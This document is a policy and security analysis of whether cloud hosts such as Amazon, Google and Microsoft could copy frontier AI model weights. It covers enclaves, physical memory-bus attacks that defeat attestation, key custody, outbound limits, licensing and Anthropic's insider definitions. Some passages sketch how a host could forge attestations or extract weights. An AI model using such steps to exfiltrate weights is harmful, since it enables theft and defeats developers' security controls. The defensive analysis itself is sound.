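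The complete system is a reference design, though, and its publication is not evidence that Claude runs this way. Irregular presented it as a step towards future deployment. The late-2025 essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch broadly similar systems by mid-2027.

The design also covers only finished models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the possibility of training inside an enclave but leave it to others to work out how, and they exclude the security of the links between accelerators. These are large omissions for a developer like Anthropic, which trains Claude on huge numbers of linked chips in Amazon's machines. A host that could not read a released Claude model might still be able to read the next one during training.

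### Amazon's claim about Nitro

Amazon's main defence is the Nitro System, which underlies its modern cloud servers whether or not a customer uses an enclave. It combines a small hypervisor with a security chip and with cards that handle storage, networking and overall control. AWS says that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. Staff doing maintenance can use only a fixed set of administrative commands. The system logs each command, and none gives access to customer data.

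AWS hired NCC Group to examine this claim. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, concluded that the design supported all seven of the assurances AWS asked about. They found no emergency way to bypass the controls and no way for a single employee to put unapproved code on a server. This is strong evidence that Nitro's design protects against a dishonest technician acting alone.

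It is weaker evidence about what the machines actually do. The reviewers relied on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. Redford and Kuan also excluded the following:

- the hypervisor itself, the firmware (the permanent software inside the hardware) and the Nitro cards
- the data centres' physical security
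- the system's resistance to an attacker with physical access
- any later change, whether AWS chose to make it or somebody forced AWS to

The last exclusion covers decisions by the host's executives and government orders, two of the events a developer has most reason to fear from a host.

Amazon has since added a software component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart from each other and from Amazon's operators, as described in Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Amazon has proved mathematically that the code maintains this separation during the main operations of starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, assuming that the hardware works correctly. At its launch in 2026, the component was available only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's latest general-purpose processor. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs, which would partly make up for what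 NCC Group could not examine.

These protections don't address someone who takes the server apart. Amazon can fairly say that standing next to a Nitro server doesn't give anyone a login. But a hardware team with unlimited time and its own server doesn't need one, because it can attach equipment to the circuit board. Amazon protects against such a team by guarding the building, and AWS's *Nitro System security in context* makes clear that Amazon itself controls who enters.

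### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that physical access is a practical threat to confidential computing by publishing three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used a device placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness. The processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. A proper fix requires changes to the processor's hardware.

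The first two attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on the type in current servers, SecurityWeek reported. It defeats the newest enclaves from Intel and AMD. It also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on an enclave in the main processor. In its summary of earlier research, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that TEE.fail can recover an Intel key used in attestation.

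A failure of attestation is probably the most serious one for an AI developer. A host that could forge an attestation could use it to get the key from the developer's key service and decrypt the copy of the weights already on its disks, without having to extract a trillion numbers from an accelerator's memory.

The chip makers do not dispute the findings, but they say their products are not meant to stop this kind of attack. Intel (2025) kept to its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Nvidia also excludes some physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's GPU protections, lists opening the chip package to probe the memory inside as one of them.

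Their position is reasonable for most customers. *TEE Anchor* points out that the attacker has to install a device on the machine, so servers in a closely guarded data centre are harder targets. This security protects against outside thieves and spies, but not against the company that operates the data centre.

Some attacks don't require a visit to the data centre. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, from May 2026, reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older AMD server chip. A developer that accepts attestations from several hardware generations therefore has to track which of them researchers have broken.

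### Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium

Protection varies considerably among the accelerators that run Claude and ChatGPT. Nvidia's is the best documented. Its confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, it also encrypts the links between GPUs, and the GPU releases its working keys only after both the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip pass checks, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

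Two papers disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 does not encrypt its memory but Blackwell's B100 does. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both generations keep the weights unencrypted in memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow, and that the hardware only controls which programs may read them. The papers also disagree about whether the H100 protects its links to other GPUs. The disagreement about memory matters mainly if an attacker can physically tap the memory, since both papers say that ordinary software cannot read it.

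Google runs its own Gemini models on private data from people's phones using hardened TPU servers, starting with the sixth generation of the chip. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls the protection comparable to a typical enclave. Administrators cannot open a command line on these servers, and only software that passes attestation can run. However, the attestation takes place inside Google and relies on Google's own Titan security chip. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

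It is unclear whether a customer such as Anthropic can use this protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1, April 2026) reported that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This is consistent with Google's account if Google uses the hardened servers only for its own services. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), which announced Google's new confidential products for cloud customers, listed only Nvidia accelerators.

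The main assurance for Trainium is Amazon's general promise about Nitro. AWS says that no operator can access data that customers send to an accelerator. *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, an Amazon text reposted by HKU SPACE, names Trainium specifically. In late 2025 Amazon also extended attestation to servers with GPUs and AI accelerators. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by Amazon staff, the system combines an attestation document from a Nitro component with Amazon's key service. A developer that used the system as supplied would rely on Amazon for the chip, the attestation and the key.

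Anthropic moves Claude between all three kinds of chip. As elsiejang1 observes, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them, so strong protection on Nvidia GPUs would do little for a model that also runs on less secure chips.

### When the investor also made the chip

Attestation signed by Amazon cannot rule out that Amazon itself is copying Anthropic's model weights. To confirm that a Trainium server is running only the approved program, Anthropic would check a signed document containing the software's fingerprints. But Amazon designed the component that signs the document, writes and signs the firmware underneath, and runs the building. It also sells rival models. If Amazon as a company decided to copy the weights, it could load altered firmware and have the hardware report the old fingerprints, and the document would look exactly right to Anthropic.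 Amazon has said nothing to suggest that it would do this, and doing so would be a serious breach of trust.

NCC Group reached the same conclusion about Google. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system gave strong protection against malicious insiders, and that private data could leak only if Google decided to allow it "as a whole organization". They described one way Google could do this. Its central scheduling system, Borg Prime, checks each server and issues it a pass, and Google could have it issue a fraudulent pass to an altered server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable, because whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden way for data to leave. Their review covered users' messages and photos, but a customer's weights on a TPU are exposed to the chip's designer in the same way.

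Self-signed attestation still has some value. In Google's system, different teams manage the scheduler, the key store and the chips under separate procedures, so that no single insider can subvert them. An executive who wanted the data would have to involve several teams, and people in any of them might refuse or reveal the plan, particularly at a company whose cloud business depends on its customers' trust. A government order backed by secrecy rules would be more dangerous, since employees who disclosed it might be breaking the law.

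Hosting on Nvidia's chips divides the power between two companies.

| Arrangement | Accelerator designed by | Building run by | Who could fake an attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium at AWS | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| TPU at Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google |
| Nvidia GPU at Oracle or SpaceX, in confidential mode | Nvidia | The host | The host with a chip maker's help, or alone through a physical attack |
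| TPU in another company's data centre | Google | The other company | Probably Google, which would need the operator's help to collect the weights |

Nvidia describes theft by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for companies that supply models. It can say so bluntly because it mostly does not run the data centres. Nvidia isn't neutral, because it owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and makes models of its own. But it would need a host's cooperation to get the weights out of a data centre, and a host would need help from Nvidia, Intel or AMD to fake the attestation. Physical attacks like TEE.fail weaken this protection because they let the host fake the attestation without the chip maker's help. If future processors prevent such attacks, SpaceX, a direct competitor, could become a safer host in this one respect than a friendly investor that uses its own chips.

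### Outside checks and keys held elsewhere

A developer can ask a third company to check the attestation. Google's Confidential Space is a service for processing data that the parties don't want to show each other or Google. Google now lets its customers use Intel's verification service before they release their keys. NCC Group (2025) reviewed a Google set-up that combined Intel's service with storage at AWS, and concluded that customers no longer had to trust Google implicitly. But Intel's service covers only hardware that Intel can vouch for, so Anthropic could not use it to check what is happening inside a TPU or a Trainium chip.

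Keeping the keys elsewhere is easier to arrange on any chip. Anthropic could run the key service on its own machines, or at a company that doesn't host the weights, instead of using the host's. The host could not then secretly decrypt the copies in storage. Anthropic would also have its own record of each enclave's requests for the key, and could refuse new ones if something looked wrong. This would not protect weights that an enclave had already decrypted, and the decision to release a key would still depend on whether the attestation could be trusted.

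Apple has put together the most complete arrangement so far. Until 2026, it ran its private AI service only on its own chips in its own buildings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how it extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system, so that nobody can add an altered machine unnoticed. At least two independent manufacturers must supply roots of trust for any component that could leak users' data. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and its devices will not communicate with any software that Apple has not approved. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google helped write an open-source version of the underlying software.

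Although the aim is to protect users' data, most of the same measures would protect weights. However, Apple was still phasing in the full protections during the summer of 2026. Where Google's Titan chip is one of the two roots of trust, protection against Google depends on the other. Apple also chose accelerators that Google did not make. An equivalent for Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator, would need either an independent company's security chip beside Amazon's or outside inspection of Amazon's firmware and chip designs thorough enough to replace one.

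Apple's example shows that a large customer can get a cloud company to open up its systems. Anthropic presumably has the bargaining power to ask for something similar, given the size of its commitments to Amazon and Google.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A simpler defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, or about 14 if the weights were compressed to four bits each.

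| Outbound limit | One byte per weight (1 TB) | Four bits per weight (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 MB per second | 116 days | 58 days |

Such limits are practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At roughly six bytes for an English word, a limit of 10 megabytes a second allows more than 1.6 million words of output every second. An outside thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out customers and attract attention. A thief who used only 1 percent of it could copy the weights in about four months, but the developer might have replaced the model by then. Google applies a stricter version of this idea to user data in its private AI service, where nothing leaves by default.

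This limit, like RAND's download quotas, may not constrain the host, because the host usually sets it on the network equipment and can raise it. The host can also copy the file to another machine in the same building over much faster internal links, or put it on a disk and carry it out.

A developer has more control over a limit enforced inside the enclave. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave can communicate only through one narrow channel, and the approved program must not send the weights through it. The host can't change that program without changing its fingerprint, so this limit is as reliable as the attestation.

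Even when the weights are encrypted, the host has the file and can keep a copy after the contract ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may store encrypted weights for years until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. By then the weights will probably be worth much less to a competitor, although a model that was dangerous when it was new may still be dangerous.

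## When the investor also has a licence: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, owns a large stake in the company and has a licence to its technology. Because of that licence, a Microsoft researcher who opened the weights of one of ChatGPT's models to learn how OpenAI built it would probably be within Microsoft's rights, whereas an Amazon researcher who did the same with Claude's weights would presumably put Amazon in breach of its contract with Anthropic. An enclave that kept Microsoft from reading OpenAI's weights would only obstruct work that Microsoft is allowed to do.

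Much of the history became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. The evidence at the trial in spring 2026 included contracts, emails and testimony.

### How Microsoft got the licence

In 2016 OpenAI moved from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's, which had offered it $50 million of computing over three years, according to court files that GeekWire examined. Microsoft made its first investment in July 2019, putting in $1 billion with an option for a second billion. In return it received a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human work.

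A year later Microsoft received an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an October 2020 text message in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". OpenAI kept the right to sell access to GPT-3, so "exclusive" meant no third company could have the same licence.

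Microsoft made two more investments, of up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that across the three deals Microsoft received an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, along with OpenAI's "know-how", the California news site Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. The know-how is valuable because weights show only partly how to build the next model. In an email of April 2022, which GeekWire reported from the trial, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and the supplier outgrew it.)

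Nadella also testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). That is mostly fair, although from 2019 Microsoft could block certain major decisions, such as a merger, because it had supplied 85 percent of the partners' money.

### The AGI exclusion

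Under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to anything OpenAI made after reaching AGI. The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is hard to test, and the 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial measure, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

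The exclusion would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's most important model, but it would not have removed that model from Microsoft's machines. While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, OpenAI would almost certainly have trained such a model on Azure, so Microsoft would have had the weights before the board voted. OpenAI would then have depended on Microsoft to obey the contract when Microsoft had the most to gain by breaking it.

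### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, and the two companies made a new agreement. Its announced terms divide OpenAI's technology into two parts (OpenAI, 2025).

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement does not define. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of independent experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI says research does not include "model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" and that Microsoft keeps its rights to these. Finetuning code adjusts a finished model for a particular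 task. Microsoft can therefore run and modify the models as well as sell access to them.

It is unclear whether Microsoft gets the weights of models that OpenAI never releases, which matters because a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would not get the weights of "research" models, but OpenAI's wording suggests that it would. OpenAI counts models meant only for internal use or research as research property, to which Microsoft has rights until 2030 or AGI, and the only exclusion it announced was consumer hardware. Fortune may still be correct in practice, because a right to use a model does not necessarily include a right to receive its weights. Lockwood, who summarised the agreement, also found the division unclear.

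The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and evidently lets it use OpenAI's technology to do so. Until someone declares AGI, models that Microsoft builds with that technology must stay under a computing limit, but OpenAI described the limit as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The contract therefore seems to let Microsoft study OpenAI's weights in private to improve a rival model.

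### The 2026 amendment

In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft and OpenAI responded with a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. In April they amended the licence to OpenAI's models and products, which still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft can still do as much with its copies of the weights as before, but OpenAI can also license those weights to others.

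OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. It clearly no longer affects the payments, and the 2025 agreement had already extended the model licence past AGI. Whether it still applies to research methods is less clear, because the April announcement does not mention them. An amendment normally leaves other terms in place, so the panel's verdict on AGI may still decide when Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's methods.

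| Agreement | What Microsoft could use | Exclusive? | End | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, with GPT-3 added in 2020 | Some "pre-AGI technologies", including a copy of GPT-3 | GPT-3: yes, though OpenAI could also sell access | AGI | Anything after AGI |
| 2021 and 2023 | OpenAI's technology and know-how | Yes, though OpenAI could also sell its own technology | AGI, or a fixed date before 2032 | Anything after AGI |
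| October 2025 | Models and products, including weights and code; research methods | Yes, until AGI | 2032 for models and products; 2030 or AGI for research | Consumer hardware |
| April 2026 | Models and products; research methods not mentioned | No | 2032 | No new exclusions announced |

### "If OpenAI disappeared tomorrow"

In November 2023, between Altman's dismissal and his return, Nadella told the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that customers did not need to worry if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing and the data. He made a similar claim to CNBC (2023) the same day.

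Microsoft almost certainly had the copies of OpenAI's models it needed to keep its existing products running, because it was already running the models in those products, which requires readable weights. To build a successor, it would also have needed OpenAI's training programs, training data and unfinished models. Nadella said "we have the data" but did not specify whose data he meant.

The licence seems to have been broad enough, except that the board that had just dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft could also declare AGI and so cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology. Such a declaration would have been hard to defend under the $100 billion profit test, though, because ChatGPT was less than a year old.

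The claim was strongest on computing. Nadella later testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and had diverted scarce machines from its own AI teams to OpenAI. If OpenAI had vanished, Microsoft could have taken those machines back.

Staff were the weakest part of Microsoft's position. Over a weekend, it set up a new subsidiary to employ Altman's team. It estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI, which suggests that it thought it needed them. In a deposition, Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave for competitors. He had also testified that by relying on OpenAI, Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core development.

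Microsoft could probably have kept serving its customers without interruption and improving the models it had, but it could not have counted on building the next generation without OpenAI's researchers. The American Bazaar reported that Nadella said at the trial he had been trying to reassure customers, and they had good reason to be reassured about their service.

The same claim would need different support today, because OpenAI now also runs on machines belonging to Oracle, Amazon and others. Microsoft may therefore have a licence to models that weren't trained on its machines and that it doesn't yet have. The April amendment makes this less of a problem for released models, because OpenAI's products generally have to appear first on Azure. Microsoft would find it harder to obtain an unreleased model on Oracle's machines if nobody at OpenAI were left to send it.

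### Selling access and licensing weights

Amazon and Google sell access to Claude, which requires much less permission. Their machines have to hold the weights, but the companies don't need the right to inspect the weights, change them or use them for anything else.

| Activity | With a right to sell access | With a licence to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions with the model | Yes | Yes, if the licence covers commercial use |
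| Keeping the file on its machines | Only to provide the service | Yes, for its own use |
| Changing the weights or making a smaller version | No, unless the developer agrees | Usually |
| Using the weights to build its own models | No | Only if the licence allows it, as Microsoft's appears to |
| Learning the developer's training methods | No | Only with separate rights, such as Microsoft's to research |

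The publicly known terms of Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic mostly concern money. Fortune reported in June that Google is contractually limited to 15 percent of Anthropic, and that in April it had committed up to $40 billion more, with $30 billion of that depending on milestones. The known terms do not include a licence for either company to modify Claude's weights, train other models from them or use Anthropic's research methods. There may be no such licence, or it may be in a confidential contract. The two companies' filings give little detail. Cape Fear Advisors observed that the Anthropic deals, the largest of their kind, appeared there only within larger totals.

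If Amazon and Google have only the right to sell access, Anthropic can object to any other use of the weights and has a reason to insist on enclaves and keys that it controls. OpenAI gave up much of that protection when it licensed its weights to Microsoft. The licence also makes ordinary theft somewhat easier, because Microsoft's researchers need readable copies to do what the contract allows, and any of those researchers could leak one.

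### What happens to the copies

Microsoft's licence expires at the end of 2032, Amazon's contract with Anthropic runs to April 2036, and SpaceX could stop hosting Claude as early as next April. When an agreement ends, the right to use the weights ends too, but the files remain until somebody deletes them. The announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 do not mention returning or deleting copies, though the full contracts may.

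Returning a file is meaningless if the other side keeps a copy, so the developer needs every copy deleted. A host would have to find the copies serving customers, those saved during training, the backups, and any on broken disks that technicians had removed. A licensee would also have to find every modified version it had made. Its contract would need to settle whether it may keep its own models built with the developer's technology. It has no practical way to delete methods its engineers have learned.

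Nobody can prove that no copy exists, but a developer has several partial checks:

- It can destroy the key. If the host only ever had encrypted files outside an enclave, this makes all of them useless at once, including any the developer doesn't know about. It does nothing about copies that the host has already decrypted.
- It can fill a disk with random data and ask for a fingerprint of the whole disk. A correct answer, if it comes from that disk, shows that there is no room left for the weights. But the host could keep a copy on another disk that it never mentions.
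- It can send inspectors to examine disks and access logs. They see only the rooms and records that the host shows them.
- It can train the model beforehand to give odd answers to a few secret questions, then put those questions to any suspicious model later. This may expose a copy in a public product, but not one that researchers study in private.

Anthropic could use all four measures with a host that has no licence, and destroying the key would be the most valuable. OpenAI is in a weaker position with Microsoft. Destroying a key would achieve little because Microsoft has readable copies of the weights. Secret questions would not settle a dispute either, because a Microsoft model could resemble OpenAI's for lawful reasons.

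If the licence covers every model OpenAI releases through 2032, the newest models Microsoft holds will be only months old when its rights expire. OpenAI would then have to rely mainly on Microsoft's written assurance that it had deleted its copies, and on the threat of a lawsuit if it had not.

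## What developers promise, and what the law requires, about weights held by a host

Anthropic has publicly promised to protect Claude's weights from theft, but it is unclear whether this covers theft by the companies that host them. People debated this in November 2025, after Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting Claude. Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Two Anthropic employees replied, and one of them could not explain the wording of a key definition.

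### The ASL-3 promise

Anthropic publicly committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. In the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and listed the attackers it meant.

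| Attacker | Did ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks | No |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
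| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it | No |

"Sophisticated" therefore describes an insider's access rather than their skill. Anthropic added the last exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Before then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka argued that weights are only as secure as the companies that host them. Claude was available in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so the weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to copy them. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine it had prepared. With unlimited access to the hardware, a competent team could then extract the weights from memory. ASL-3 covered corporate espionage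 teams and made no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic had promised a protection it probably did not have.

The claim about the weights' location is well supported. Habryka was guessing when he doubted that Anthropic had cameras in these data centres or access logs it could trust. For the claim about extraction, he cited Anthropic's confidential computing design, reasoning that Anthropic would not have described what data centres needed if its hosts already had it. That evidence is indirect, and the physical attacks on enclaves that researchers published in 2025 support the claim better.

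Habryka had long thought Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious and doubted that its policy revealed much about its real priorities, but he did not call the company reckless. He wrote partly to make his doubt about the policy common knowledge, so that people would push for governance that doesn't rely on companies enforcing their own policies. In a postscript, he said he suspected that hosting by Microsoft made things worse, because he understood its data centres to be less secure than the other two companies', but he stressed that he was not confident. The Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft somewhat supports this suspicion, although it concerned email and login keys.

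### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant a host could not extract the weights even with a senior executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

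The two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere if that standard does not protect against a host's executives. But someone who read only the first answer would probably conclude that the standard does protect against them.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said that theft by a host was out of scope. Karnofsky doubted that host companies have teams for stealing from their partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. At ASL-3, Karnofsky worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and did not think theft by a host added much to that risk.

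Another reply cited Amazon's Nitro System as an example of how a competent cloud company keeps its own staff away from customers' data. This is a good answer to Habryka's remark that data-centre executives could walk up to the machines and probably log in, but not to the argument about a hardware team, because NCC Group's review of Nitro excluded physical attacks.

### Who counts as an insider

The exclusion helps Anthropic only if a host's staff are "insiders". Karnofsky thought they could be, and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and was confident that the word meant Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors. RAND's report on securing weights does not settle the question. One commenter found a phrase in it implying that people other than employees can be insiders,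 but also that it almost always mentions only employees.

Habryka guessed that Karnofsky's definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders, and that he did not believe thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

They turned out to be counting different people. The policy's definition referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre manager may well have. Karnofsky had taken it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves and, even after asking around, was not sure why the policy was worded differently.

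| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | A host's executive or technician | Did ASL-3 promise protection from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the machines (Habryka) | Is an outsider | Yes, if they work as a corporate espionage team |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the machines | Is a sophisticated insider | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Is one only if authorised | Yes, unless they are authorised or another exclusion applies |

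Karnofsky's clarification therefore weakened Anthropic's defence. As Habryka pointed out, most managers and executives at a host presumably are not authorised to access the weights, so the exclusion would not apply to them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but was not confident. This second defence depends on how good the protection is rather than on the exclusion, and Anthropic has not published enough for an outsider to judge that.

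Habryka was probably right about the wording. The policy's list of attackers mentioned "internal employees", and Anthropic explained the May 2025 exclusion by arguing that few employees could steal a model. Neither passage suggests that Anthropic was thinking of Amazon's technicians. Habryka estimated a 75 percent chance that a neutral judge would agree with him. However, Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers", which isn't a guarantee against every team at every company. Whether it broke the promise also depends on security measures it keeps confidential.

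Another commenter noticed a further problem with the exclusion. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an insider's account. If ASL-3 does not cover people with access to the machines, its promised protection against criminals may be weaker than it looks.

### Would a host try it?

Habryka guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. That year ended in November 2026, but a successful theft would probably stay secret, so nobody can tell how good the second guess was.

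Part of Habryka's argument was a calculation about an imagined near future. He assumed that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights would make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that Microsoft would have a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft is financially worthwhile unless getting caught would cost more than 30 percent. His precedent was Volkswagen, which lost about a third of its market value in two days in 2015 after US regulators revealed that it had cheated on emissions tests. A 10 percent chance of a similar loss would roughly cancel the expected gain.

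Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected that companies don't make this kind of calculation about a felony that could send their executives to prison. For an ordinary year, his is the better argument, because the executive who gives the order risks prison while shareholders get most of the gain. But Volkswagen's managers faced the same risk when they cheated on emissions tests and, as Habryka noted, apparently had less to gain.

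### The policy since 2026

Habryka had suggested several changes to Anthropic's policy. He most wanted an explicit exception for the major hosts, but also suggested using a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky promised to argue for a clearer policy, but also said that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains none of the three repairs. It does not name Amazon, Google, Microsoft or any other host, and it does not settle whether their staff are insiders. Anthropic has removed the list of attackers, along with the detailed lists of required controls, which it now considers too rigid. It instead promises to maintain or improve the existing ASL-3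 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". An outsider could no longer make Habryka's argument, because the policy does not list the attackers that these protections should stop.

Anthropic (2026) still publishes a non-binding plan from October 2024 that gives some idea of the controls. Under the plan, more than one person must approve access to the weights, access is temporary, and the employee must use a hardware security key. Anthropic also planned to monitor who reads the weights and to plant fake ones as bait. Most of these measures restrain Anthropic's own staff or people who break into its systems. The fake weights might catch a curious technician at a host, but a more careful one could identify the real weights by seeing which file the accelerators load.

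In the part of its current policy most relevant to rival hosts, Anthropic recommends that all developers of AI that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. That security should be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so if Google and Anthropic both joined one, Anthropic could trust Google as a host without special protection. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

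For the same models, Anthropic recommends controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". The policy does not address protecting Claude from Amazon's chief executive, though it would be strange to guard against one chief executive and not the other.

Anthropic now reports on its security in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It can remove details about the organisations it works with, and details its contracts require it to keep secret, from the public versions, so these may reveal little about hosts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses weight security as one of the measures that restrict Anthropic's own models when its staff use them, rather than as protection against a host copying the weights.

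Some of Anthropic's internal checks could apply to a hosting contract. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships, and employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures and don't assess whether the weights were safe.

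### OpenAI and Google

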